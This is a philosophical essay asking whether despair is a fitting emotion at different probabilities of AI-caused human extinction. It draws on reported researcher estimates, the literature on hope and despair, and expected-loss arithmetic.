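# Whether despair about AI fits the probability one gives to catastrophe

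## The estimates, the emotion, and what it means for an emotion to fit

AI researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Well-known researchers have given figures from very low to above 99 percent. Despair is, roughly, a painful loss of hope or hopefulness about something a person still wants. Philosophers disagree about the details, some of which matter a good deal when the person wants humanity to survive.

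Take two AI researchers, Ruth and Omar, both invented. They want the same future, one in which people are still alive and still running their own affairs a century from now. Ruth thinks there is a 99 percent chance that AI will prevent it. Omar thinks 15 percent. If Ruth despairs, is her despair correct? If Omar despairs as well, has he made a mistake, or is a 15 percent chance of losing everybody already enough? (Grant both of them that human extinction would be very bad. Anyone who doubts that has a quarrel with Ruth and Omar alike, and it's a different quarrel.)

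### What the numbers are numbers of

For years such figures circulated mostly among people who worked on AI, but in September 2026 they reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

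Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), alarmed people further by replying that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He is also quoted there as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports a post by Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that concern among AI developers generally rises with seniority.

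Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Sceptics saw a sales pitch, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares. Coxon had already denied that it was a marketing stunt. The denial is fairly credible because Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, but it could show only that the estimate was sincere, not that it was sound.

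Some of the shock came from people inside and outside AI labs understanding percentages differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10 percent can mean, inside a lab, that nobody knows what this technology will do. People outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. If Omar's 15 percent is meant in the lab's sense, it roughly means "I don't know", and it isn't obvious what anyone should feel about that.

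The estimates are also of different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* attributes a figure of 99.99 percent, near Ruth's end of the range, to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but secondhand and without a date. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports that Nate Soares gave a lower figure with a much tighter deadline in a podcast interview. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

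| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", no further detail | not stated | Axios |
| Nate Soares | more than 50% | human extinction | within ten years | Mint |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe, loosely described | not stated | Axios |
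| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | not stated | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | the death of all humans | within ten years | Stanciuc |

Hubinger's figure is close to Hinton's but covers only ten years. His credence in extinction at any time has to be at least that high, and if AI could also kill everyone later, it is probably higher, perhaps well above Hinton's range. Amodei's 25 percent covers any way for things to go very badly, so he could hold it while giving extinction itself a few percent. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that leaves people alive. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids this ambiguity by stipulating that he means only extinction by AI.

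Readers easily mistake conditional statements for overall estimates. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of the alarm, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die. He could believe that firmly and still have a low p(doom) if he also thought that people would fix alignment first or hold off. Soares's "more than 50%" already includes the possibility that people change course. He does not regard extinction as inevitable, and he wants limits on scaling up AI. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, according to GDN Online, and he worries about systems that might soon improve themselves. A high number therefore doesn't always go with a belief that nothing can be done, so one has to know which beliefs produced it to judge whether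 a person has grounds for despair.

The numbers are also imprecise. Hinton told CNN, as Axios reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, agrees that the guesses are wild and still ranks doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Surveys and forecasting panels differ in that they pool many such guesses. Somebody at 99.99 percent gives humanity one chance in ten thousand, and it is hard to see what evidence could make a gut feeling that precise. Ruth and Omar are invented, but they at least have the same outcome and the same century in mind.

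### Correct, useful, decent

Gowers writes that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be. That "ought" can mean at least three things, and an example that doesn't involve AI shows how they can differ.

A football fan's team is two goals down with five minutes to play, and a rich stranger offers the fan ten thousand pounds to feel hopeful about winning. The money gives the fan a reason to want to feel hopeful, but it doesn't change the team's chances. If they were too poor for hope before the offer, they still are. Suppose instead that the opposing goalkeeper collapses with chest pains and the other side has no substitutes left. The team's chances improve, and hope would be about the right response to them, though it would also be a rotten thing to feel while a man is lying on the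 grass.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it is correct about its object, whatever else may be good or bad about having it. *Hope*, Rioux's survey of the recent literature, uses the example of fear, which fits if its object really is fearsome. Whether the fear is cowardly or helps anyone run faster is a separate question. Rioux isn't writing about AI, and philosophers of hope and despair generally aren't either, so applying their views to Ruth and Omar goes beyond what they claim. Similarly, the effect of despair on Ruth's sleep or work doesn't settle whether her despair fits, and neither does the thought that it is disloyal to colleagues who are still trying. Those may be excellent reasons for her to get rid of the feeling, just as ten thousand pounds is an excellent reason for the fan to acquire one.

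There is also the question whether the belief inside an emotion suits the evidence, which Rioux treats as a standard of its own. Someone who walks into a dark shed and takes a coiled rope for a snake has a reasonable fear of a harmless thing. Ruth could be in that position. If she has weighed her evidence with care and 99 percent is nonetheless far too high, her despair is understandable and still doesn't fit. Two things have to go right for her, then. The future has to be about as bleak as she thinks, and despair has to be the correct response to a future that bleak. (What the "real" chance of a one-off event could be, over and above the chance on the best available evidence, is a notorious puzzle. The best-evidence reading will do here.)

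All this assumes that emotions represent the world, accurately or inaccurately. Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, calls that view deeply entrenched and rejects it. He argues instead that people express their cares and commitments through emotions, and that whether an emotion fits depends on the whole range of a particular person's concerns. If he is right, whether 99 percent warrants despair may have a separate answer for Ruth, for Omar and for each of their colleagues. The bribe example is a problem for this view, because the fan sincerely cares about the ten thousand pounds, and a defender has to explain why that concern doesn't make the fan's hope fit.

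Moellendorf raises a less drastic complication in *Hope and Reasons*, arguing that reasons sometimes permit hope but never require it, except perhaps as a remedy. If something similar holds for despair, Ruth's 99 percent could make her despair permissible without implying that a calmer colleague with the same estimate is making a mistake. The claim that anyone who doesn't despair is missing something is much stronger than the claim that despair fits.

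### Despair and its neighbours

Ruth has several other unpleasant emotions open to her, and some of them may fit where despair does not.

Fear fits harm that may or may not come, and Seneca, Descartes and Hume all describe the frightened person as still uncertain of the outcome. Seneca thought fear and hope go together because both belong to a mind in suspense about the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), Descartes also paired them, holding that anxiety always accompanies hope, whereas despair and confidence are absolute opposites. Hume thought that when an event is uncertain, the mind alternates quickly between picturing it and picturing its absence. Each picture brings joy or sorrow, and these feelings outlast the pictures and mix. People call the mixture hope if joy predominates and fear if sorrow does.

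Sadness is broader than despair, since people can be sad about losses of every size, both past and expected. Grief is sadness over a serious loss, typically one that has already happened. A daughter can grieve for a father who died at ninety without despairing about anything.

Resignation is the hardest to tell from despair, because the resigned person and the despairing person may both believe that something they wanted cannot happen. Han-Pile, in *Guises of Despair*, separates them by desire, since the resigned person has stopped wanting it. Someone who sincerely says that the human race had a good run is resigned. Ruth isn't, because she wants the future as much as Omar does.

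### Hope when the odds are long

If despair is a loss of hope, it helps to know what a hoping person has. Milona, in *Finding Hope*, sets out what philosophers call the standard account. A person S hopes that P if and only if

1. S desires that P, and
2. S believes that P has a probability between 0 and 1.

The second condition rules out hope for outcomes people regard as certain or impossible, though they can still wish for what they regard as impossible. Any probability in between is compatible with hope, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly all philosophers allow hope for extremely improbable outcomes. Optimism requires more if it includes a belief that the good outcome is more likely than not. So on the standard account Ruth, who gives humanity one chance in a hundred, can hope without being optimistic.

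That may be too simple. In 2009 the philosopher Ariel Meirav described a husband who comes home delighted with a lottery ticket and a wife who is unmoved by it. They want the money equally and agree that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand. Meirav says that he hopes and she despairs, yet both satisfy the two conditions, so hope can't consist in those conditions alone. The wife is an odd example of despair, since Meirav describes her look as one of amused indifference, but the structure of the objection still holds.

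Adrienne Martin's example of two patients is closer to Ruth's situation. Alan and Bess have terminal cancer and join an early trial of a drug that they know has less than a 1 percent chance of curing them. Those odds are slightly worse than Ruth's one in a hundred. Their desire to live is equally strong. Bess can't help daydreaming about a cure, and the slim chance keeps her spirits up and is her reason for joining. Alan keeps pointing out how slim the chance is and says he enrolled to benefit others. As Milona makes clear, in Martin's telling both of them hope, though very differently. Other writers have since used Alan as an example of despair.

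Meirav argues that Bess differs from Alan in having a favourable view of whatever lies outside her control, be it luck, nature or the gods. There are counterexamples in both directions. Martin imagines a job-seeker who despairs even though she sees her family and social programmes as helping her, and Milona adds that someone can hope a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a decent result. Andrew Chignell thinks the difference lies in attention, with the hoping person dwelling on the outcome as possible and the despairing person dwelling on it as improbable.

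Milona would rather revise the standard account than add to it. On his version, hope requires that the belief that P is possible directly shape the desire for P. A diner named Cynthia wants pie and takes for granted that she will get it. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, her desire becomes a hope, and she starts trying to catch the waiter's eye. In despair, a person may still believe the outcome is possible, but that belief no longer shapes the desire. For example, a sports fan admits that her team could win, but she is sure it won't and can't be bothered to watch. Rioux objects that this account requires the despairing person to believe both that the outcome is possible and that it won't happen, while people seem able to despair of something and stay agnostic about whether it will occur. That seems right, since a parent whose child is missing can despair on the second day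 with no settled view of how the search will end.

All of these proposals explain the difference between Alan and Bess by something other than the probability. In joint work that Rioux reports, Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale say that Bess has made a mistake. They judge hope by its shape and its size. Her hope has the right shape, since a cure is valuable and possible, but it is too big, since odds under 1 percent are not encouraging. Martin thinks neither patient has to be at fault. Bess may need to lean on the chance to hold her life together, and Alan may need his energy to prepare for death, so each way of looking at the odds suits the person who has it.

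Rioux leans towards Martin. Once we have asked whether the desire is for something truly valuable and whether hoping serves the person's ends, Rioux doubts that anything remains for fittingness to measure. The football fan is a difficult case for this view. There is nothing wrong with wanting to win, and the stranger's money makes hoping well worth the fan's while, yet the hope still looks wrong about the match. Someone on Martin's side could answer that it looks wrong only because we suspect the fan now overrates the team's chances. That reply has some force, but if a fan judged the odds accurately and still felt eager anticipation because of the money, the anticipation would still seem not to fit the score.

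If Martin is right, Ruth's figure of 99 percent doesn't determine how she should feel, and two people who share it could rightly feel differently, as Alan and Bess do. If Milona and Stockdale are right, the odds stop being encouraging at some point, and Ruth is far closer to that point than Omar, whichever side of it she is on.

### Two accounts of despair

In *Despair and Hopelessness*, Kwong thinks that the objection from despair confuses two meanings of "hope". Hoping requires only a desire that the person registers and a belief that the outcome has some chance. Being hopeful requires having thoughts and feelings about that chance that are good on balance. A woman with every symptom of COVID can hope that her test will be negative without being hopeful about it. Meirav's wife likewise hopes to win the lottery but isn't hopeful that she will.

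A person can lose hope by ceasing to hope or by ceasing to be hopeful. Kwong reserves "hopelessness" for the first case, in which she stops hoping because she no longer believes there is any chance. Suppose an amateur takes a car engine apart, looks at the pieces, and concludes that she can't possibly put it back together. Even if she is wrong, her belief is enough to end her hope. She may still wish for a working engine, and she may be perfectly cheerful as she goes off to do something else. A person in despair still hopes but isn't hopeful. Despair requires hoping, since somebody who saw no chance at all would have nothing to feel bad or good about.

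According to Cardiff University's *On Hope and Despair (Part II)* (2024), a plainer statement of the same view, people who despair of an outcome they believe is possible often do so because they can't see any way it could happen. They grant that the obstacles can be overcome in theory but can't picture anyone overcoming them. Kwong argues that believing the odds are low is neither necessary nor sufficient for despair. Bess is hopeful at odds of under 1 percent, while someone who thinks the world is out to get her may despair of an outcome with decent odds.

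The two conditions call for different remedies. A hopeless person needs evidence that the outcome is possible, while a despairing person already believes that and needs to see a way to reach it. Ruth's own estimate already allows for survival, so telling her it is possible wouldn't help. She would need to see how a treaty or a technical advance, for example, might actually come about. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon warned in a thread that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but in the same thread called himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination", because recent incidents had made agreements between American labs more viable. He was gloomier about preventing a global race. If Kwong's account is right, a person can be as alarmed as Coxon without despairing, at least about the part of the problem he sees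 a way to solve.

Other philosophers define despair differently. Trudy Govier treats despair and hopelessness as one state, which includes the belief that the desired outcome is impossible. Jakob Huber recognises a "resignative" despair in people who still desire what they believe impossible. Kwong replies that this isn't despair, because the standard examples of despairing people, including Alan and Meirav's wife, all believe that what they want is possible. Anthony Steinbock reserves the word for the loss of the ground on which a person can hope for anything. Kwong points out that this doesn't explain despair over a single outcome. But human extinction would be an unusual single outcome, because nearly all of Ruth's other long-range hopes depend on avoiding it.

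Kwong's definition has its own weakness, which is that it counts too much as despair. One of his examples is a driver named Samantha, who hopes that her car won't need major repairs but isn't hopeful, because it has been making loud clanking noises. Under the definition, Samantha despairs over a garage bill, though most people would say that she is worried. The definition seems to be missing something about the depth of the pain or the importance of what the person wants.

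Han-Pile supplies both and requires much more. In earlier work with Robert Stern, she described what she now calls despair from desire: a person believes that something of great value can neither be obtained nor come about on its own, but can't stop desiring it. Her everyday examples are unrequited love and the wish to break an addiction while believing one can't. The desire and the belief conflict, which leaves the person frustrated and unable to act.

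Han-Pile has since added despair from loss, in which a person believes that something of great value is gone and can neither be retrieved nor return by itself. Read literally, this covers most bereavements, but she calls the wording preliminary and fills it in with cases from literature. One is Oscar Wilde in prison in 1897, writing to the lover who he believes has abandoned him. Wilde reports a flood of anguish and rage, a year of doing nothing but wringing his hands, and a temptation to settle into his misery. The counterpart for AI is less obvious, because extinction hasn't happened. But Ruth may already have lost something, such as the ordinary assumption that children born this year will grow old. That loss may not be beyond repair, since better news could restore the assumption.

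Kwong holds that a despairing person must still believe that what she wants has a chance, whereas Han-Pile holds that a person in despair from desire must believe that it has none. Ruth believes that what she wants has one chance in a hundred, so she meets Kwong's condition but not Han-Pile's.

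## The view that despair fits only a near-certain catastrophe

Ruth's one chance in a hundred is the difficult part of her position, so it helps to start with a case in which people have no chance at all. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks each member of his audience to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives continuing after one's own death, not personal survival of death, which he doesn't believe in. Neither this scenario nor his other one involves AI, and both stipulate that the catastrophe will happen, while Ruth and Omar can only estimate its probability.

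Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they would be dead by then. He also doubts that they would weigh the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture. He thinks they would be dismayed, and that much of what they do would seem less worth doing. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in the many people it would spare over a long time, so a researcher who learned about the asteroid would have much less reason to continue. Yet researchers already know that they may die before their work pays off, and this doesn't discourage them. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

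In the asteroid story our friends and children die early, which alone could explain the dismay. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, but no one will come after them. Scheffler finds it plausible that "apathy, anomie, and despair" would be widespread in such a world. James's characters even lose interest in sex, and the British government, hoping that the infertility may be temporary, opens national porn shops to revive it.

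Scheffler isn't persuaded that disappointed expectations explain all this, even though most of James's characters grew up thinking that humanity would carry on, whereas we grow up knowing that we will die. He thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in the value of their activities from the outset.

So far these are predictions about how people would feel, and a predictable feeling can still be mistaken. Scheffler adds that the end of humanity would strike people as a reason to lose interest in things, whereas a mineral deficiency might only cause them to. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that it would be a good enough reason. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she grants that the news would be disorienting, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". The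 example is Alvy Singer, the schoolboy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and doomed. On Scheffler's view, Alvy would have had a point if the end were eighty years away instead of billions. Wolf thinks he would still have had plenty of time and reason to do his homework, and that the rest of us could go on making beautiful things and helping each other.

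Timmerman makes a similar argument in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. He imagines an artist, Alice, who is commissioned to carve an ice sculpture for a single evening. Nobody may photograph it, the guests won't discuss it with anyone else, and it will melt by dawn. Halfway through the carving, Alice learns that the human race has become infertile. The guests will still enjoy the sculpture exactly as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she is probably making a mistake if it now seems less worthwhile to her. He suspects that most people's projects are more like Alice's than like the cancer researcher's. He still thinks it can be appropriate to lament the end of humanity, but he uses "lament" for any serious negative attitude and doesn't try to decide whether despair is appropriate.

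Wolf and Timmerman defend the worth of homework and ice sculptures, but Ruth's despair is about something slightly different: whether there will be people in a hundred years. She could agree with them completely, teach an evening class, plant an orchard, and still feel that despair. If she knew for certain that there would be no people then, and still wanted there to be, this narrower despair would have about as good a claim to fit as any despair could. Wolf gives her a reason to keep it from spreading to activities such as planting the orchard.

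### When the certainty goes

A good deal changes if the astronomers give the asteroid a 99 percent chance of hitting instead of calling it certain. If the value of cancer research lay entirely in the long run, certain doom would eliminate that value, while a 99 percent chance of doom would leave 1 percent of it. A 15 percent chance would leave 85 percent, and a scientist who had been willing to work on something as uncertain as a cure for cancer would hardly resign over the difference. Scheffler's reasoning about long-term projects therefore applies to Ruth in a weakened form, and to Omar hardly at all.

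Nobody in Scheffler's story works on deflecting the asteroid, because everyone knows that the collision will happen and that building a rocket would be pointless. If the collision were 99 percent likely, building the rocket would be the most important project in the world, unless the remaining 1 percent were entirely a matter of luck. Similarly, part of the chance Ruth still gives humanity may depend on what people like her do next, and in that case her estimate leaves her plenty of reason to go to work.

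Even in the novel, despair doesn't set in as soon as births stop. In the passage that Scheffler quotes, suicides rise and a universal listlessness sets in once people have become convinced that the infertility is irreversible. This is fiction, and Scheffler claims no special authority for it, but it is believable that people would despair only after they stopped thinking births might resume.

Scheffler's own position is less clear. He says at the start that he normally takes the continuation of human life for granted, although he knows a sudden catastrophe could end it at any time. So the mere possibility of extinction doesn't trouble him. But he concludes that many things would matter less to us without *confidence* that others will live on, and a person can lose confidence long before becoming certain of extinction. A 50 percent chance of extinction would be enough to destroy it. Whether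 Omar is confident at 85 percent depends on the comparison. Somebody who is 85 percent sure that a shop is open is fairly confident, but nobody would board an aeroplane with an 85 percent chance of landing safely. Scheffler's scenarios are therefore the clearest case of fitting despair, but we can't tell from them how far the probability of catastrophe can fall below certainty before despair stops fitting.

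### Treating the matter as closed

Anyone who holds that despair fits a 99 percent chance of catastrophe but not a 15 percent chance must explain why a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind at some point. The best available reason is that a despairing person treats the good outcome as no longer possible.

A woman's husband is having an operation that kills 15 of every 100 patients, and the surgeon tells her that her husband will probably survive. If she is frightened, she need not have been wrong about anything, because "probably" still leaves the chance of death that frightens her. But if she is in despair, and has stopped wondering how it will go and begun working out how to tell the children, she has made a mistake. She has been treating his survival as something that won't happen when it is much more likely than his death. If the operation killed 99 of every 100 patients,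 the surgeon could not correct her in this way. He could only tell her that one patient in a hundred survives, which she would already know.

Omar gives catastrophe a 15 percent chance, so he is in the position of the woman whose husband will probably live. If he despairs, a colleague can correct him by pointing to his own estimate. Ruth, by contrast, puts the chance at 99 percent. Omar may still have every reason to be afraid, but on this view his estimate warrants fear rather than despair. People do say "I'm worried, but I haven't despaired", and they seem to mean that despair differs from worry in more than strength.

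Han-Pile's earlier paper *Hope and Agency* has an argument that fits well with this. She adds a third patient, Chris, to Alan and Bess, who differ so much in spirit at odds of under 1 percent. Chris hears how small the chance of success is, sees that the drug will very likely not work for him, and despairs of ever being in remission. Han-Pile explains that a very low probability leaves hope formally possible but is also, implicitly, a reason not to hope. Good odds are themselves a reason to hope. Ruth could reason as Chris does, but the same reasoning would lead Omar to the opposite conclusion.

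It would be convenient to have a probability of a good outcome below which despair fits rather than hope. Han-Pile considers building a minimum probability into the definition of hope but decides against it. She can't see where to set it, because odds that are good enough for an optimist may be much too low for a pessimist, and any minimum would exclude people like Bess, whose hope is among the most interesting kinds. These are good objections to a minimum for *having* hope, but they might not rule out a minimum for hope to be *fitting*, since Bess would still count as hoping, only more than the odds support. We would still need a principled way to choose that minimum.

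### Two thresholds

The philosopher James Fritz, in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, offers one that doesn't consist in picking a percentage. Fritz considers two rules about how open an outcome must be for hope to fit:

- **Possibility Threshold:** it is enough that the outcome is still an open possibility.
- **Suspension Threshold:** hope fits only where it is rational to suspend judgment about whether the outcome will happen.

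To suspend judgment about whether something will happen is to have a middling degree of confidence that it will, without believing either that it will or that it won't. "Believing" here means outright belief, which a person expresses by saying "the shop is shut" without adding "probably". A person can believe something outright and still admit, if pressed, a small chance of being wrong.

Fritz argues from a baseball case, illustrated here with an invented score. Baseball has no clock, so the batting side can in principle keep scoring until its last out. Suppose the home team is twelve runs behind with one out left. The next thirteen batters could still all hit home runs, so the Possibility Threshold implies that the odds don't make a fan's hope of winning any less fitting than in a tied game. That seems wrong. Most of the crowd has already left, justifiably believing that their team has lost.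 Under the Suspension Threshold, that justified belief is why hope no longer fits. If the team were one run behind with two players on base, no sensible fan would believe either that it would win or that it would lose, and hope would fit again.

Fritz prefers the Suspension Threshold, and the car park example is not the only reason to do so. The threshold also applies to worry. A supporter of the visiting team who still worries about losing a twelve-run lead makes much the same mistake as a home fan who still hopes, and one rule explains both. It also fits Seneca's pairing of hope with fear. Fritz counts it in the threshold's favour that people with quite different theories of knowledge can accept it. If "possible" means "not ruled out by what one knows", the Possibility Threshold gives no clear answer until we decide what knowledge requires. A philosopher who thinks it requires complete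 certainty will say that the fans in the car park don't know their team has lost, so a win is still possible. But that philosopher can agree that the fans are right to believe their team has lost.

Under this rule, if Bess's evidence entitles her to believe outright that the drug won't cure her, her hope doesn't fit, however much it helps her. Anyone who agrees with Martin that Bess has made no mistake will want to either reject the rule or deny that her evidence is that strong.

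Fritz is writing about hope and worry, so it takes some further work to get to despair, and nobody should blame Fritz for the result. For Ruth, the argument would go like this:

1. Hope for an outcome fits only where it is rational to suspend judgment about whether it will happen.
2. Ruth's evidence entitles her to believe outright that humanity will not keep its future.
3. So hope for that future doesn't fit.
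4. When hope for something of very great value doesn't fit, and it still makes sense to want the thing, despair fits.

The fourth step, the new premise, is fairly plausible about the survival of humanity, but it isn't true of everything people value. A widower may want his wife back thirty years after her death. Hope would be absurd, yet sadness seems to fit better than despair. A defender could say that despair would be *permissible* for him and that he has moved on to another permissible response. That reply also makes the conclusion about Ruth more modest.

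For Omar, the argument needs a different premise, that hope and despair can't both fit the same outcome at the same time. It also needs his hope to fit. The Suspension Threshold doesn't quite establish that it does, since the threshold is only a minimum, but if hope fits any outcome, it probably fits one that is enormously valuable and more likely than not. Kwong would object to the new premise because, on his account, a person in despair is still hoping. He could accept a similar premise, that despair and hopefulness can't both fit, and Omar's odds are good enough for hopefulness too.

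### A lottery with a hundred tickets

The second step of Ruth's argument may fail, because 99 percent may not be enough for outright belief. Suppose a woman has bought one of the hundred tickets in tonight's lottery, and exactly one ticket will win. She has a 99 percent chance of losing. May she believe outright that her ticket will lose?

Many philosophers think that someone who holds one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery shouldn't believe that it will lose. Her ticket is no different from the others, so if she may believe that it will lose, she may believe the same of every other ticket. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, and she knows that one will. The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is for her to think that her ticket will very probably lose, but suspend judgment about whether it will. Ordinary behaviour supports this view to some extent. If a friend tells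 her before the draw that she has lost, she can ask how the friend knows, and "there were a hundred tickets" isn't a proper answer. People also tend to keep their tickets until the draw.

If that is right, the ticket holder passes the Suspension Threshold, and her hope may fit at odds of one in a hundred, the same odds as Ruth's. If Ruth's evidence is of the same kind, her hope may fit too, and if hope and despair can't both fit, her despair doesn't. The view would then fail at the probability it was meant for. A higher probability of catastrophe wouldn't change this. In a lottery with ten thousand tickets, each has a 99.99 percent chance of losing, the figure Axios attributed to Yampolskiy, and the same reasoning applies.

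Some philosophers would rather keep the belief and live with the contradiction. They hold that a high enough probability, say 95 percent, always entitles one to believe, and they point out that we put up with similar trouble elsewhere. The author of a long history book believes each sentence in it and also believes that there is a mistake in there somewhere. On this approach the ticket holder may believe that she will lose, and Ruth may believe that humanity will. The cost is that everybody who buys a ticket and hopes is making a mistake about the lottery. (Some people have always thought so.)

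### The kind of evidence, and the stakes

The baseball example makes the lottery case more puzzling. A team twelve runs behind with one out left still has a minute chance of winning, and so does a ticket in a large enough lottery. Yet the fans can reasonably believe that their team has lost, while the ticket holder, it seems, cannot reasonably believe the same of the ticket. Something other than the size of the chance must explain the difference.

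Suppose Anna is one of a hundred equally good candidates for a job and has heard nothing. Ben, who applied for a similar job, has had a rejection letter, but the office is so chaotic that there is a 1 percent chance the letter was meant for somebody else. Both have one chance in a hundred. But Ben may reasonably believe that he hasn't got the job, and it would be a bit sad if he kept hoping for it. Nobody would say the same of Anna. The difference may be that Ben could get the job only through a mix-up that would call for an explanation, whereas Anna could get hers without anything going wrong, since somebody had to get it.

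Ruth could have arrived at 99 percent in either way. She might have imagined a hundred courses that the next century could take, judged them about equally likely, and found that people keep control of their future in just one of them. That makes her like Anna, and hope may still fit. Or she might have an argument that companies will build superintelligence before anyone can align it and that it will then take control, with 1 percent left over in case she has slipped up somewhere. That makes her like Ben. If the argument is good enough to justify outright belief, hope no longer fits and despair may. It is odd at first that the route to a number should decide what a person may feel about it, but Anna and Ben make it a good deal less odd. (Disagreement among experts could also oblige Ruth to suspend judgment, whatever her route.)

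How probable something must be before a person can believe it outright might also depend on the stakes. Suppose a man is 97 percent sure that his biscuits contain no nuts, which is sure enough for him to eat one himself. Then a guest with a severe allergy asks about them. He should read the packet, and some philosophers think that he may no longer even believe outright that the biscuits are safe, although his evidence hasn't changed. If they are right, Ruth would need to be much more than 99 percent sure of catastrophe before she could rule out survival, because people who wrongly rule it out may stop doing things that could have prevented the catastrophe. The high stakes would also prevent Omar from believing outright that humanity will survive, so hope and worry could both fit at 15 percent, which sounds about right.

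But suppose one person has a 99 percent chance of losing a business and another has a 99 percent chance of losing everybody on earth, on equally good evidence. If higher stakes always make outright belief harder to justify, the first person's despair might fit while the second person's didn't, because the second loss is so much worse. That is surely backwards. The better reply is that the man with the biscuits still believes they are safe but shouldn't act on that belief until he has checked. Stakes then affect what Ruth ought to do and how much despair would fit if any does, but they don't change the threshold.

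### Three conditions at three probabilities

The table applies three conditions for despair to the survival of humanity, assuming that the person values it greatly and still wants it. The middle row uses the premises added to Fritz's rule above. None of the three philosophers applies these conditions to AI, so the verdicts about AI are this report's own.

| Condition for despair | 99 percent chance of catastrophe | 50 percent | 15 percent |
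|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that the good cannot be obtained or come about (Han-Pile) | Not met, unless "cannot" means "has no serious chance" | Not met | Not met |
| Hope being unfitting (built on Fritz) | Met if the evidence justifies outright belief in catastrophe; not met if it resembles a lottery | Not met | Not met |
| Seeing no way to the good (Kwong) | Often met, but not if there is a narrow route in plain view | Could go either way | Often not met, but met if nobody can picture how survival would come about |

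Han-Pile presents her condition as the reverse of the standard account of hope. Read that way, it implies that despair doesn't fit even a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. But people who say they can't break an addiction, as in her example, rarely mean that the probability is exactly zero. They mean that they won't break it, whatever they try. If that belief is enough, Ruth may meet the condition, and the condition is close to outright belief that the good outcome won't occur. The lottery problem then applies to it too.

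At 50 percent, despair is not fitting under either Han-Pile's condition or the one built on Fritz. A person who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not isn't justified in believing either that it will happen or that it won't. Some people will find this verdict much too mild for an even chance that everyone dies. Defenders of the view have to say that the horror such a person feels is extreme fear rather than despair.

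The row for Kwong differs from the others because whether a person can see a way to an outcome is only loosely related to how likely that outcome is. Suppose the asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting, and the remaining 1 percent rests on a rocket that is ready to launch. Everyone on earth can picture how they would survive, because the rocket could hit the asteroid and make it miss. By contrast, a patient might have an illness from which 85 percent of people recover, though no doctor knows why. Neither she nor anyone else can see a way to her recovery, but it would be odd to tell her that despair fits. Omar could be in a similar position if he gives humanity an 85 percent chance of survival because earlier predictions of disaster have mostly failed, but has no idea how anyone will align a superintelligence.

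This doesn't undermine Kwong's claim, because he uses the missing path to explain why people despair and never says that it makes their despair correct. It is a problem for anyone who hoped to distinguish Ruth from Omar by what each of them can picture. A missing path can still be evidence, since survival is probably less likely if capable people have searched for years for a way to align superintelligence and found nothing. But Omar's 15 percent should already reflect that, and if it does, he can't count the missing path again as a reason for despair.

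## The view that a 10 to 20 percent chance already warrants grave emotion

Omar thinks there is a 15 percent chance that everyone will die, including everyone he has ever met, and he may find the distinction between fear and despair a bit too fine. The simplest argument on his side is that if the strength of an emotion should depend on what is at stake, it should presumably depend on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. When everyone could die, the expected loss is enormous even at a fairly low probability.

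### The arithmetic

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A 15 percent chance that all of them die is an expected loss of over 1.2 billion lives, more than ten times the number who died in the Second World War. At 10 percent the figure is 830 million, and at 20 percent it is nearly 1.7 billion. (This counts the catastrophe as everyone's death. A future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs would need a different sum.)

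Ruth's 99 percent comes to about 8.2 billion lives, which is only 6.6 times Omar's figure. Including future generations would increase both losses but not the ratio between them. An earthquake that kills 6,600 people differs from one that kills a thousand by the same ratio, and someone appalled by the first isn't indifferent to the second. So if Ruth's estimate warrants about the gravest emotion a person can have, Omar's warrants something nearly as grave.

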